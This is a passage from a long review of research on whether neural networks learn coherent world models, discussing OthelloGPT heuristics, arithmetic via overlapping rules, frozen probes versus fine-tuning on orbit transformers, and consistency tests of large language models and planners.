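Under one of these rules, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4 before, so it sometimes changes squares it shouldn't, and later layers have to correct them.

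Other neurons detect patterns that make a move legal, such as a diagonal of the opponent's discs with the player's own disc at the end. In layers 4 to 6, the researchers found neurons that detect 75% of Othello's 1,036 such patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 (where 1 is perfect), and 91% with a score above 0.9. When they switched off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, and other moves hardly changed. Some neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because corner squares are seldom legal early on.

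*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested this account more systematically. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

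But the rules they found are only part of the mechanism. In a narrower test, the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a particular move legal. For squares outside the center, the move lost at least 99% of its probability in only 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The network evidently has other ways to find the same moves. The researchers also mention circuits that carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next, which can't be described by a short rule about a few squares.

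Many of the rules in this "bag of heuristics" compute the state of the board, as a world model would. The same network scored 0.98 on compression, so many fallible rules can add up to a nearly coherent whole. One commenter on the 2024 report goes further, pointing out that even an ordinary program for finding legal moves runs as a long series of local checks. If those checks ran in parallel, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules.

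The transformer's design leaves few alternatives to local rules. Othello-GPT has 8 layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time. It also can't start from the finished board of the previous turn, because that board exists only in the later layers, which the early layers of the next turn can't read. The researchers acknowledge that their network may be close to the best this design allows, and that they can't rule out that it has learned a single compact algorithm in addition to the local rules.

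### Arithmetic from overlapping rules

Local rules also appear in networks trained on ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, their main example, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a recognizable pattern. One neuron, for example, is active when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180.

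No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each rule raises the scores of many wrong answers, but 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer. More rules applied to the problems the network got wrong than to those it got right, but in total those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support.

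The same mechanism was present early in training. The researchers examined saved copies of one model from different stages of training and found that its final set of rules built up gradually, with no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier method. However, these models store a number such as 226 as a single token. Column addition, which children learn, needs separate digits, so a model that reads numbers digit by digit might learn something closer to it.

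### Shortcuts through long sequences

A network can also use a shortcut to track a state exactly without following it step by step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a way to compute an automaton's states with far fewer layers than the sequence has steps.

They proved that a transformer can always do this with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The transformer combines moves before applying them to a state. On the line, each move is a function that takes every position to a new one, so the first layer can combine two neighboring moves into a single function. The next layer combines pairs of pairs, and so on. Seven layers can cover 128 moves this way, without any layer going through the positions one after another.

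Some worlds need even fewer layers. In the version of the line that Liu and colleagues used, a move into a wall is allowed but leaves the walker in place, so "left, right" from position 1 ends at 2 instead of returning to 1. A two-layer transformer can track the walker's position by finding the last time it was at either end and adding up the moves since then. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on this task, some of its attention patterns picked out the most recent visit to an end.

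For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 transformers trained on 100-step sequences was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind, but accuracy fell on sequences of a different kind.

Parity is the clearest case. The state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A transformer can count all the 1s and then look up whether the total is even. In 100 random bits, the total is between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time, so training includes hardly any examples from which to learn whether totals outside that range are even. If 80% of the bits are 1s, the total is usually around 80, well outside the range. The transformers' accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and also on longer sequences. An LSTM, which updates its state at every step, remained perfectly accurate.

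The network has learned a count instead of the state, so it can treat two histories with the same parity differently if their counts differ. The paper's remedy was to have the transformer write out each intermediate state and to bias its attention toward recent tokens. The transformer then updated the state one step at a time and did well on unfamiliar sequences.

These networks received the correct states as labels during training, which ordinary sequence models don't. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by turning the task into code. The network predicts the next token, and occasional print commands reveal the state. Transformers still failed, but some recurrent networks did well.

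Chance also affects which method a transformer learns. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. Some learned to combine neighboring rearrangements, as in the shortcut above. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then narrowed down the rest by a less reliable method. Which method a model learned sometimes had a large effect on how well it handled long sequences. The researchers could steer a model toward either method with a preliminary training task. They found no evidence that any model tracked the order step by step.

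*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers learn largely separate solutions for sequences of different lengths, whereas recurrent networks reuse what they learn across lengths. This could help explain the transformer's low respecting score on the line. "Right" and "stay, stay, right" lead to the same position, but a network with a separate method for each length wouldn't necessarily represent them alike.

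### Championship games and random games

In Othello, the choice of training games strongly affects how a network performs on unfamiliar positions. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 tests found that the network trained on random games was almost perfectly coherent. The one trained on championship games failed the compression test completely and did poorly on the distinction test, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.27.

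They also ran the detour test from their taxi study on both networks. The table shows the share of games with no illegal moves:

| Training games and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random, random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Championship, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

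The perfect score without detours is less impressive than it looks. If the network always starts from the opening position and plays its top move, every game will be the same. On real championship games it had not seen in training, its top move was illegal about 5% of the time.

When 1% of moves are detours, about 55% of 60-move games contain none. The championship network completed 66% of games, so it recovered in roughly a quarter of those with a detour. Cao and colleagues think the network has probably memorized statistical patterns in its training games. That is plausible, but the random-game network also trained on far more games, so the comparison doesn't show whether the kind of game or the number of games explains the difference.

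### Three new tasks on the board

Detours change the sequences but not the task. To test transfer, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their five types of network to answer one of three questions after every move of an Othello game:

- Majority: are there more black discs or more white ones?
- Balance: does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half?
- Edge: does black have more discs along the edge?

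The true board determines all the answers. The table gives accuracy for networks that started from random weights, followed by accuracy for networks that had first learned to predict moves:

| Network | Majority | Balance | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5% → 79.2% | 80.6% → 85.6% | 81.6% → 96.4% |
| LSTM | 78.6% → 90.1% | 86.4% → 92.7% | 95.3% → 98.2% |
| Transformer | 75.4% → 95.6% | 85.5% → 96.5% | 96.7% → 99.6% |
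| Mamba | 81.6% → 93.7% | 88.8% → 93.1% | 95.2% → 98.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1% → 97.0% | 89.1% → 97.6% | 96.9% → 99.5% |

Next-token training helped every network on every task. For the transformer, it cut errors on the majority task from 24.6% to 4.4%.

Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with a stronger bias toward the state transfer better. They combined the two Othello scores into one ratio, respecting / (1 − distinguishing), and correlated it with transfer. They report the sizes of the correlations, between 0.46 and 0.97, but not their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, but a higher ratio goes with lower accuracy, which is the opposite of what their argument requires.

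Much of this is due to the untrained RNN. Its answers were close to coin tosses, which gave it a distinguishing score of 0.99 and a ratio of 22.8, while no other network's ratio was above 4.6. It was also the worst or nearly the worst on every task. Without it, the correlation with accuracy on the edge task weakens from −0.96 to −0.43. Among the five pretrained networks, the correlations with accuracy are still between −0.6 and −0.7, though five networks are too few to establish a trend. A caption in the paper describes a different ratio, respecting divided by distinguishing. That ratio rises with accuracy, but it also rises when a network confuses states.

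The respecting score alone correlates better with accuracy, at about 0.5 to 0.8 across the ten networks. But it can't explain why the transformer made far fewer errors on all three tasks after next-token training, which left its respecting score almost unchanged and lowered its distinguishing score.

The difference in labels may explain this. In the inductive bias probe, a coin toss decides each board's label, so two boards that differ by one disc often have different labels. A network that tends to give similar boards the same answer will get a low distinguishing score. The same tendency helps on the new tasks, because changing one disc seldom changes which color is ahead.

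The transfer results therefore support the claim that next-token training teaches a network something about the board that it can use on other tasks, but they don't show that it has learned the whole board. If there are 18 black discs and 12 white ones, a network can have the colors of any two discs wrong and still name the right majority. Naming the color of a single disc that has no effect on the next move, such as the one on E1, would be a harder test. If networks keep only what they need to find the legal moves, next-token training should help much less with that.

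## The dispute over fine-tuning tests and frozen probes

Vafa and colleagues had to fine-tune the orbit transformer to predict forces before they could score its predictions, and fine-tuning changes a network's weights. The poor scores could mean that the transformer never encoded anything like a force, or that fine-tuning destroyed the encoding. Christian Internò, Jumpei Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning caused the poor scores.

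### Forces in a frozen network

The researchers trained a transformer of the same size as the original on 10 million orbits, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to its activations at the tenth of its 12 layers. The probe had 10,000 training examples and had to give the force on a planet at the next time step. The researchers then tested it on solar systems with properties outside the training range, and compared it with other methods:

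| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen transformer | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| Small neural network as the probe | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 | 81.5% |

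The transformer evidently processes the positions in a way that makes forces much easier to read, but the readout is rough. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most 83% of the variation, and the average error is a quarter of the true force. On our solar system, the probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its error for Uranus was about 70%.

The researchers also used symbolic regression to look for a law in the probe's output. The best formula was 0.1/r² plus nested sines, which they count as recovering Newton's inverse-square law. But in one of the two simpler formulas they list, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance, and in the other it grows out to about 22 AU.

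### How fine-tuning can damage a network

Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after fine-tuning. Weights in the first five layers changed by less than 2%, and those in most of the later layers by around 10%. The activations in these later layers changed greatly. Among the neurons that changed most, they looked for the one that best tracked each physical quantity. Its correlation with that quantity fell by about 0.15 for speed and for distance from the sun, but didn't fall for mass.

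They call this erasure, which seems too strong. A neuron can lose 0.15 of its correlation and still carry a lot of information, and the lost information may have moved to neurons outside the group they examined. Fitting a new linear probe to the fine-tuned network would be a more direct test.

Fine-tuning can cause such damage because it usually adds a new output layer with random weights. Training to correct this layer's early errors also changes the layers below it, even if those were already right. Internò and colleagues cite a 2022 study of this effect by Ananya Kumar and colleagues.

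Suppose a network correctly adds up two pulls, a and b, giving each a weight of 1, and a new output layer multiplies the total by v, which starts at 2. The right answer is a + b, so training only needs to reduce v to 1. But if b is zero throughout the fine-tuning data, training in small steps changes both v and the weight on a until their product is 1, with v at about 1.82 and the weight on a at about 0.55. The output is then right when b is zero, but when b isn't zero, it gives b a weight of about 1.82 instead of 1. Freezing the network and fitting only v would have given the right answer in every case.

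Fine-tuning can also make a poor network look good. Internò and colleagues tested networks trained to predict the next state of a simulated gas, including one set trained on supernova explosions. Those networks predicted badly, and linear probes of their activations couldn't recover the gas's internal energy. In the case the researchers highlight, the probe's average error was 140%. After full fine-tuning, the error was 18% and the correlation with the true energy was 0.71. The network had learned to estimate energy during fine-tuning, so the test did not measure what it had encoded before.

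Comparing the model with a network fine-tuned from random weights would expose this problem. Vafa and colleagues made that comparison for Othello and the walker on a line, but not for orbits.

Fine-tuning did little harm in the two gas simulations that the networks predicted well. For a turbulent layer of gas, the correlation was 0.81 after full fine-tuning and 0.83 with the frozen probe. For the envelope of a giant star, the average errors were 21% and 18%, respectively. The collapse to 0.05 on orbits therefore needs a more specific explanation than the general effect of fine-tuning.

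### Narrow data and the larger force test

Internò and colleagues attribute this result to narrow fine-tuning data. When they rebuilt the fine-tuning dataset for our solar system, the star's mass was always 1, because the only star was the sun. In the original training data, stellar mass varied. They argue that fine-tuning on such data does not train a network to retain quantities that are useful only for predicting other systems.

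This could explain why the fine-tuned network fails around other stars. It doesn't explain the inaccurate force arrows in the original study, because Vafa and colleagues tested those on the same eight orbits that supplied the labels. A network that had lost information about other stars could still have predicted the forces on those orbits correctly.

The complaint also doesn't cover the larger force test, whose fine-tuning data came from thousands of systems with stars of different masses. Yet Internò and colleagues use the supposed erasure of distance to explain a formula from that test. The formula they give for the fine-tuned network is identical to the one Vafa and colleagues published for their first sample, including the constants 0.24 and 1.45. It also contains the distance r twice, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network could no longer represent r.

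The larger test doesn't settle the dispute in the other side's favor either, because the planets' masses were hidden from the network and the forces varied enormously in size. But narrow data can't explain the failure in that test.

The comparison between 0.91 and 0.05 is also uneven. The probe had 10,000 examples from varied systems, whereas the solar-system dataset has about ten labels for each of eight planets. The fine-tuning may have differed too. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and Internò and colleagues list a rate of 0.001. Vafa and colleagues tried rates up to 0.0005 and found that 0.0002 worked best. The replication may therefore have damaged the network more than the original experiment did.

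The table's row for fine-tuning only the last layer helps separate these causes. This fine-tuning can't erase anything in the layers below, but the correlation was still only 0.65. The drop from 0.91 to 0.65 must therefore have another cause, such as the choice of labels or of layer. Damage to the network can explain at most the further drop to 0.05.

A fairer experiment would give both methods the same labels. If a linear probe fitted to the eight planets' labels also failed on new systems, the cause would be the data. Full fine-tuning itself would be the cause if it still scored near zero with 10,000 varied examples and a low learning rate.

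### What a readable force shows

Even if the probe beat the raw coordinates in a fair test, the result wouldn't establish what the probe had found. The star's pull on each unit of a planet's mass depends only on the star's mass and its distance from the planet, and the input includes the planet's position. A weighted sum of the coordinates x and y can't give the distance, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are equally far from the star, but the distance is easy to compute from x² and y². The probe could therefore beat the raw coordinates as long as the network computed some suitable nonlinear function of position.

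The planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the probe probably didn't recover it. Planet masses in the original data differ by a factor of up to 10,000, and an average error of 25% would be impossible over that range without the mass. The forces in this test must therefore have been scaled or the masses nearly constant, which means the probe in effect measured acceleration.

Researchers have long worried that a probe might learn the task on its own instead of showing what the network has learned. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed fitting the same probe to arbitrary labels to see how much it could memorize. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) recommends comparing probes of increasing capacity, because a powerful one may recover information that the network hasn't organized in a usable way. Memorization is not a serious concern in the orbit replication,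 because a weighted sum worked about as well on new systems as a small neural network did.

But a physical quantity can be readable from a network's activations even if the network hasn't learned any physics. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) studied a network that predicts video of a swinging pendulum, and searched its activations for quantities that stay constant. The quantity found correlated with the pendulum's energy at 0.967 to 0.975 in three trained networks, and at 0.17 to 0.91 in six untrained ones. Even with random weights, the untrained networks transformed their input in enough different ways that a formula fitted to their activations sometimes came close to the energy.

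Internò and colleagues do not report an untrained network as a control for the orbits. It would probably do badly, but only because its random embeddings would not encode which coordinate bins are neighbors. A harder control would be a weighted sum of simple functions of the coordinates, such as their squares and 1/r².

The result also doesn't distinguish a Newtonian model from a Keplerian one, because Liu and colleagues could read the force fairly well from their Keplerian network too (R² of about 0.9). The frozen orbit transformer did no better than that network, although the two studies used different data and Internò and colleagues used harder tests.

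Their own theory supports this. They derive an upper limit on a linear probe's error, and this limit shrinks as the network's prediction error shrinks, as long as the physical quantity isn't too nonlinear. They reason that a good network must encode how the state is about to change, and that the change in a smooth quantity is roughly a weighted sum of those changes. Any accurate predictor of this type would therefore pass the probe test, including one that fitted ellipses, so a successful probe is little evidence of anything beyond accurate prediction in such networks.

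### What a hundred labels can show

The inductive bias probe has the opposite weakness, because it fine-tunes 109 million weights on 100 labels. Vafa and colleagues kept the datasets small on purpose and compared the network with an oracle that had the same labels.

But the linear oracle only had to fit a weight for each of the six numbers in the state. The transformer's state, if it has one, is mixed into 768 activations with everything else it uses to predict the next bin. With only 100 labels, a learner will tend to rely on whatever is most prominent in those activations. A network could therefore fail this test even though it encodes the star's mass faintly but accurately, and a linear probe trained on 10,000 labels would find it.

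The paper by Vafa and colleagues predates this criticism, but it gives reasons for not relying on probes. A probe may be able to read several versions of the state from the same activations, and it can't show which one the network uses. A probe's score also depends on how the tester represents the state, such as whether Othello pieces are labeled "black" or "mine", whereas the paper's test requires knowing only which inputs share a state. A fine-tuning test also resembles how people adapt large pretrained models to new tasks.

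That last reason is a good defense of the test as a measure of usefulness, because if fine-tuning destroys a network's encoding of speed and distance, someone who fine-tunes it for a new physics task will get poor results. It is a weaker defense of conclusions about what the network learned before fine-tuning.

One of their checks gives some evidence against gradual erasure, at least in Othello. They varied the number of fine-tuning steps while keeping 100 labels:

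| Fine-tuning steps | Transformer, respecting | Transformer, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.775 | 0.585 |
| 50 | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| 500 | 0.714 | 0.629 |

The scores hardly change after step 50, and the distinguishing score was already low after ten steps. If every step destroyed more of the model's representation of the board, the scores should keep falling. Damage could still have occurred in the first few steps, when the new output layer is at its worst. Scoring the copies after fitting only that layer, and again after full fine-tuning, would show how much damage there was.

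### Information that a network doesn't use

Other studies have found that probes can read quantities that make no difference to a network's predictions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained on nested brackets. A probe could partly read how deeply nested each position was (correlation 0.67), but removing the directions it used didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in networks that count objects in images. Some activations could flip the answer even though probes found little information about the count in them.

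In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) come closest to testing this for orbits. They trained small networks to predict the next state of several physical systems, including a planet around a star. They then used a linear probe to find the direction that encoded a quantity such as energy, replaced the value along that direction with the value from another state, and let the network make its prediction. If the network used the energy, its output should have changed in line with the inserted value.

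For the planet, probes accounted for 80% of the variation in energy and 99% of the variation in angular momentum, but the correlations between the inserted change and the change in output were only −0.02 and 0.04. The researchers found the same pattern in a much larger network for fluids, with 158 million parameters.

This shows that a quantity can be almost perfectly readable and have no detectable effect, but it isn't evidence against the networks using Newtonian mechanics. Energy and angular momentum stay constant along an orbit, and Newton's method doesn't require either to find the next position. They would be more useful to a Keplerian network, because they determine the size and shape of the ellipse. These networks also received the planet's velocity directly, so they didn't have to work out an orbit from its history.

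The null result has two further weaknesses. Liao and Cao found that their networks encoded the quantities redundantly, so an edit to one direction leaves other copies in place. They also summarized each prediction with a single number. A faster planet moves farther right on one side of its orbit and farther left on the other, so real effects could cancel out in the average.

In the pendulum networks, the energy-like quantity drifted as the predictions went further ahead. Bao's edits pushed it back toward its starting value, which reduced the error by only about 3%. Random corrections of the same kind typically raised the error by about half. This suggests that the quantity affects the predictions, although in one of the three networks several random corrections worked better than pushing the quantity back.

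A physics network may also rely on quantities that aren't in textbooks. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald examined more than 20,000 features in Walrus, a network that predicts how fluids and similar systems behave. Some features played similar roles in different flows, but only intermittently, and they didn't match the standard ways of breaking a flow into parts. If the orbit transformer also relies on unfamiliar quantities, asking whether it encodes "the force" may be the wrong question.

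### Changing the encoded force

To decide between these readings, researchers would need to change the force that the frozen orbit transformer encodes and see whether the predicted orbit changes. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues report this experiment. It would resemble the Othello edits, or the edits to the intersection encoded in the taxi network, which changed the network's next turn.

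Newton's theory says exactly what should happen. Take a planet on a circular orbit of 1 AU around a star five times as heavy as the sun, with weekly observations. Each week, gravity pulls the planet about 0.07 AU away from a straight line, or five of the transformer's position bins. Suppose the researchers double the encoded force without changing anything else:

- If the network uses the force, the next predicted position should move about five bins toward the star. If they double the force again at every later step, the planet should fall to a third of its original distance before swinging back out, just as it would if the star had suddenly doubled in mass.
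- If the force is readable but unused, the orbit should stay the same.
- If the edit has really changed the encoded position, the network may treat the planet as closer to the star. Gravity is twice as strong at 0.71 AU, so the prediction could jump by as much as 20 bins.

The choice of planet matters because gravity bends Neptune's path so little in a week that doubling the force would make no visible difference, regardless of what the network had learned.

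The edit also has to reach every copy of the force. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues found that they had to change dozens of directions in a video network's activations together to alter the direction of motion it encoded. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that physical information in video generators was easiest to read in the middle layers, but that disturbing earlier layers affected the output most. An edit at the tenth layer, where Internò and colleagues read the force best, may therefore come too late to work. The researchers would need to try several layers, check with a probe that the doubled force persists in later ones, and compare the result with random edits of the same size.

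The two kinds of network that Liu and colleagues trained could be used to calibrate the method. If doubling the force bends the predicted orbit in the network with a context of two positions but not in the one with a context of a hundred, the method can distinguish a network that uses forces from one that doesn't. If the original transformer then responded as Newton's law predicts, the test would be at fault for its failure after fine-tuning. If it didn't respond, the probe would have found a force that the network never uses to predict orbits.

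## Whether the findings carry over to large language models

The taxi and orbit networks were each trained on a single kind of sequence. Large language models are trained on text about almost everything, including street maps and Newton's laws, and many of them reason in writing before they answer. The taxi network's incoherent world model is therefore only indirect evidence about large language models, which researchers have tested separately.

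### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues included one such test in their 2024 paper. Three people sit in three seats, and a language model receives statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the statements so far. A further statement is legal if it fits at least one of these arrangements.

For example, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because B and C can be two seats apart only if A sits between them. After either statement, a coherent model should accept "B is in seat 1" and reject "C is in seat 2".

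The researchers didn't have access to token probabilities, so they asked each model in words whether a further statement was possible, and let it reason step by step first. To measure compression, they tried five further statements after two different histories that led to the same state. As in the taxi study, a single disagreement gave that state a score of 0. They also tested whether the models could solve puzzles with enough statements to fix the whole arrangement:

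| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

(The paper's text says that no model scored above 40% on compression, but its table lists 0.53 for Qwen.)

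GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on the compression test. These tasks test somewhat different skills, since a fully specified puzzle has one answer, while the compression test requires working out what remains possible when there may be several arrangements left.

The scoring also turns moderate error rates into low scores, because each state takes ten judgments. Suppose GPT-4 judged each statement correctly 84% of the time and its errors were independent. It would give the same answer after both histories with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73, and pass all five comparisons with probability 0.73⁵, or about 0.21. So a model that usually worked out the right arrangements but got about one judgment in six wrong could have received GPT-4's score, though that error rate would still be poor for a puzzle with three people.

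Asking each question several times, with some randomness in the answers, would help tell these explanations apart. If GPT-4's answers after a single history contradicted each other as often as its answers across the two histories did, the low score would not be evidence that it had represented the two histories differently. The researchers always took the most probable next token, so their results don't include this comparison.

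### Filling in forces from ten examples

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave a version of their force test to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt contained a planet's positions and the strength of the force at ten of them, with no explanation of what the numbers represented. The models had to fill in the strength at the other positions.

The force times the squared distance from the sun is constant along an orbit. In the printed prompt, this product is 0.02118 at the second time step and 0.02119 at the fifth. Those two positions are almost equally far from the sun, so they would also fit many other rules, and a solver would have to compare examples at different distances to identify the right one. But anyone who guessed the right rule could calculate every missing value.

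The three language models' answers did not follow Newton's law. Unlike the trained orbit model, which had never been given the law, these models had it in their training text and only needed to recognize that it applied, so being able to state a law evidently doesn't guarantee using it. However, the task also involved fitting a curve to ten unlabeled numbers, and a person who knows Newton's law might miss the connection too. Telling the models that the numbers were forces would show how much of the difficulty came from not recognizing what they were.

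Newer models have since overtaken every model used in these two tests. The scores date from 2024 and 2025, so they can't establish how models from late 2026 would perform.

### Planners trained on optimal and random plans

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) repeated part of the taxi experiment with a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, to write plans for two simple worlds. In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks and can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In Logistics, an airplane carries packages between locations.

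Some copies of the model trained on optimal plans, some on random sequences of legal actions, and some on random sequences that never returned to an earlier state. On new problems of a familiar size, the copies reached the goal 97% to 100% of the time.

The researchers then stopped each plan at a random step and checked whether the model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. They also tested the Blocksworld copies, which had trained with three to five blocks, on problems with six:

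| Training plans | Legal actions ranked first, Blocksworld | Legal actions ranked first, Logistics | Goal reached with six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 82% | 0% |
| Random, no repeated states | 36% | 33% | 53% |
| Optimal | 9% | 4% | 59% |

The low ranking scores after training on optimal plans resemble the distinction scores of the shortest-path taxi model, and the same objection applies, since even a perfect predictor of optimal plans could score low. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal actions almost perfectly in all the copies, so the low scores don't mean the information was missing. In the copies trained on random plans, probes could also tell whether the arm was empty, but they were much less accurate about which block was on which. Emami and colleagues call this partial recovery of the world model.

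The last column suggests that a better world model does not always bring better transfer. The copies with the best ranking scores reached no goals with six blocks, although 72% of their plans contained only legal actions. Their training plans had at most five actions and often doubled back, so the copies had little practice in reaching a distant goal. With ten blocks, no group reached the goal more than 6% of the time.

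### Predicting an environment and acting in it

Some developers train agents to predict the result of each action, hoping that a more accurate model of the environment will lead to better decisions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*) checked whether correct predictions were responsible for the improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a garbage can.

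One copy earned rewards for predictions that resembled what actually happened next. Another earned them for matching an observation from an unrelated moment, and the reward for a third was a coin toss. The table shows the results when the agents could choose from a list of permitted actions:

| Reward in training | Correct predictions | Success on a single try | Tasks solved at least once in 64 tries |
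|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Matching the true next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Matching an unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The copy trained on the wrong observations predicted correctly half as often as the copy trained on true observations, but it kept most of the gain in single-try success. When the agents had to write actions without a list, the copy trained on true observations did worst of the three.

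Other effects of training seem to explain most of the gain. Before training, the agent failed to execute any action on 63% of its steps. After training, that fell to less than 20%, and the agent also considered more alternatives and repeated itself less. An agent's success therefore isn't good evidence that its model of the environment has improved.

But the experiment doesn't show that agents can manage without a world model, because the copy trained on unrelated observations may have kept what it already knew about kitchens and learned only to answer prediction questions wrongly. In one example, it wrote that heating the apple in the microwave wouldn't work, then tried it and succeeded. Che and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of Rubik's cubes by Prakhar Gupta and others, whose results suggest that a world model does help. Training on the true states of the cube made those states easier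 to read from the network, and the easier they were to read, the more the network gained from later training.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument about coherence from states to concepts. It argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake. If a language model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it could pass the same exam without understanding the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

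The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example, and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When they had to judge whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper doubles this last figure, so that guessing scores 1.)

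These figures have no human baseline. The paper gives examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but no group of people did the same tasks. Some labels also required judgment, such as deciding whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias.

A second test comes closer to measuring coherence. The researchers asked a model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%, DeepSeek-R1 2% and o3-mini 1.5%. R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This may explain their consistency, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, contradicted itself only 4.5% of the time.

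A consistent model can also be wrong. R1 hardly ever contradicted itself, but it failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 35% for GPT-4o.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 models answer 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they solved only 86% of the groups when solving a group required answering all four variants correctly on each of four tries.

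Part of this drop is expected because every answer in a series must be correct. A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would have a 61% chance (0.97¹⁶) of getting 16 answers right in a row. The models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked first, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries, so it usually failed the same questions every time.

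A model that failed one variant seldom failed the others, as it usually would if those failures came from a missing skill. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon solved 80.5% of the groups consistently, only slightly more than the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four variants had been unrelated. Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but did well on the other three. This suggests that particular pictures and wordings are hard, even for models that can do the task.

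Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from misreading an image, which has little to do with states and rules. About 8% look more like the heuristics in small networks. In these, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of an altered question, such as a well-known riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed.
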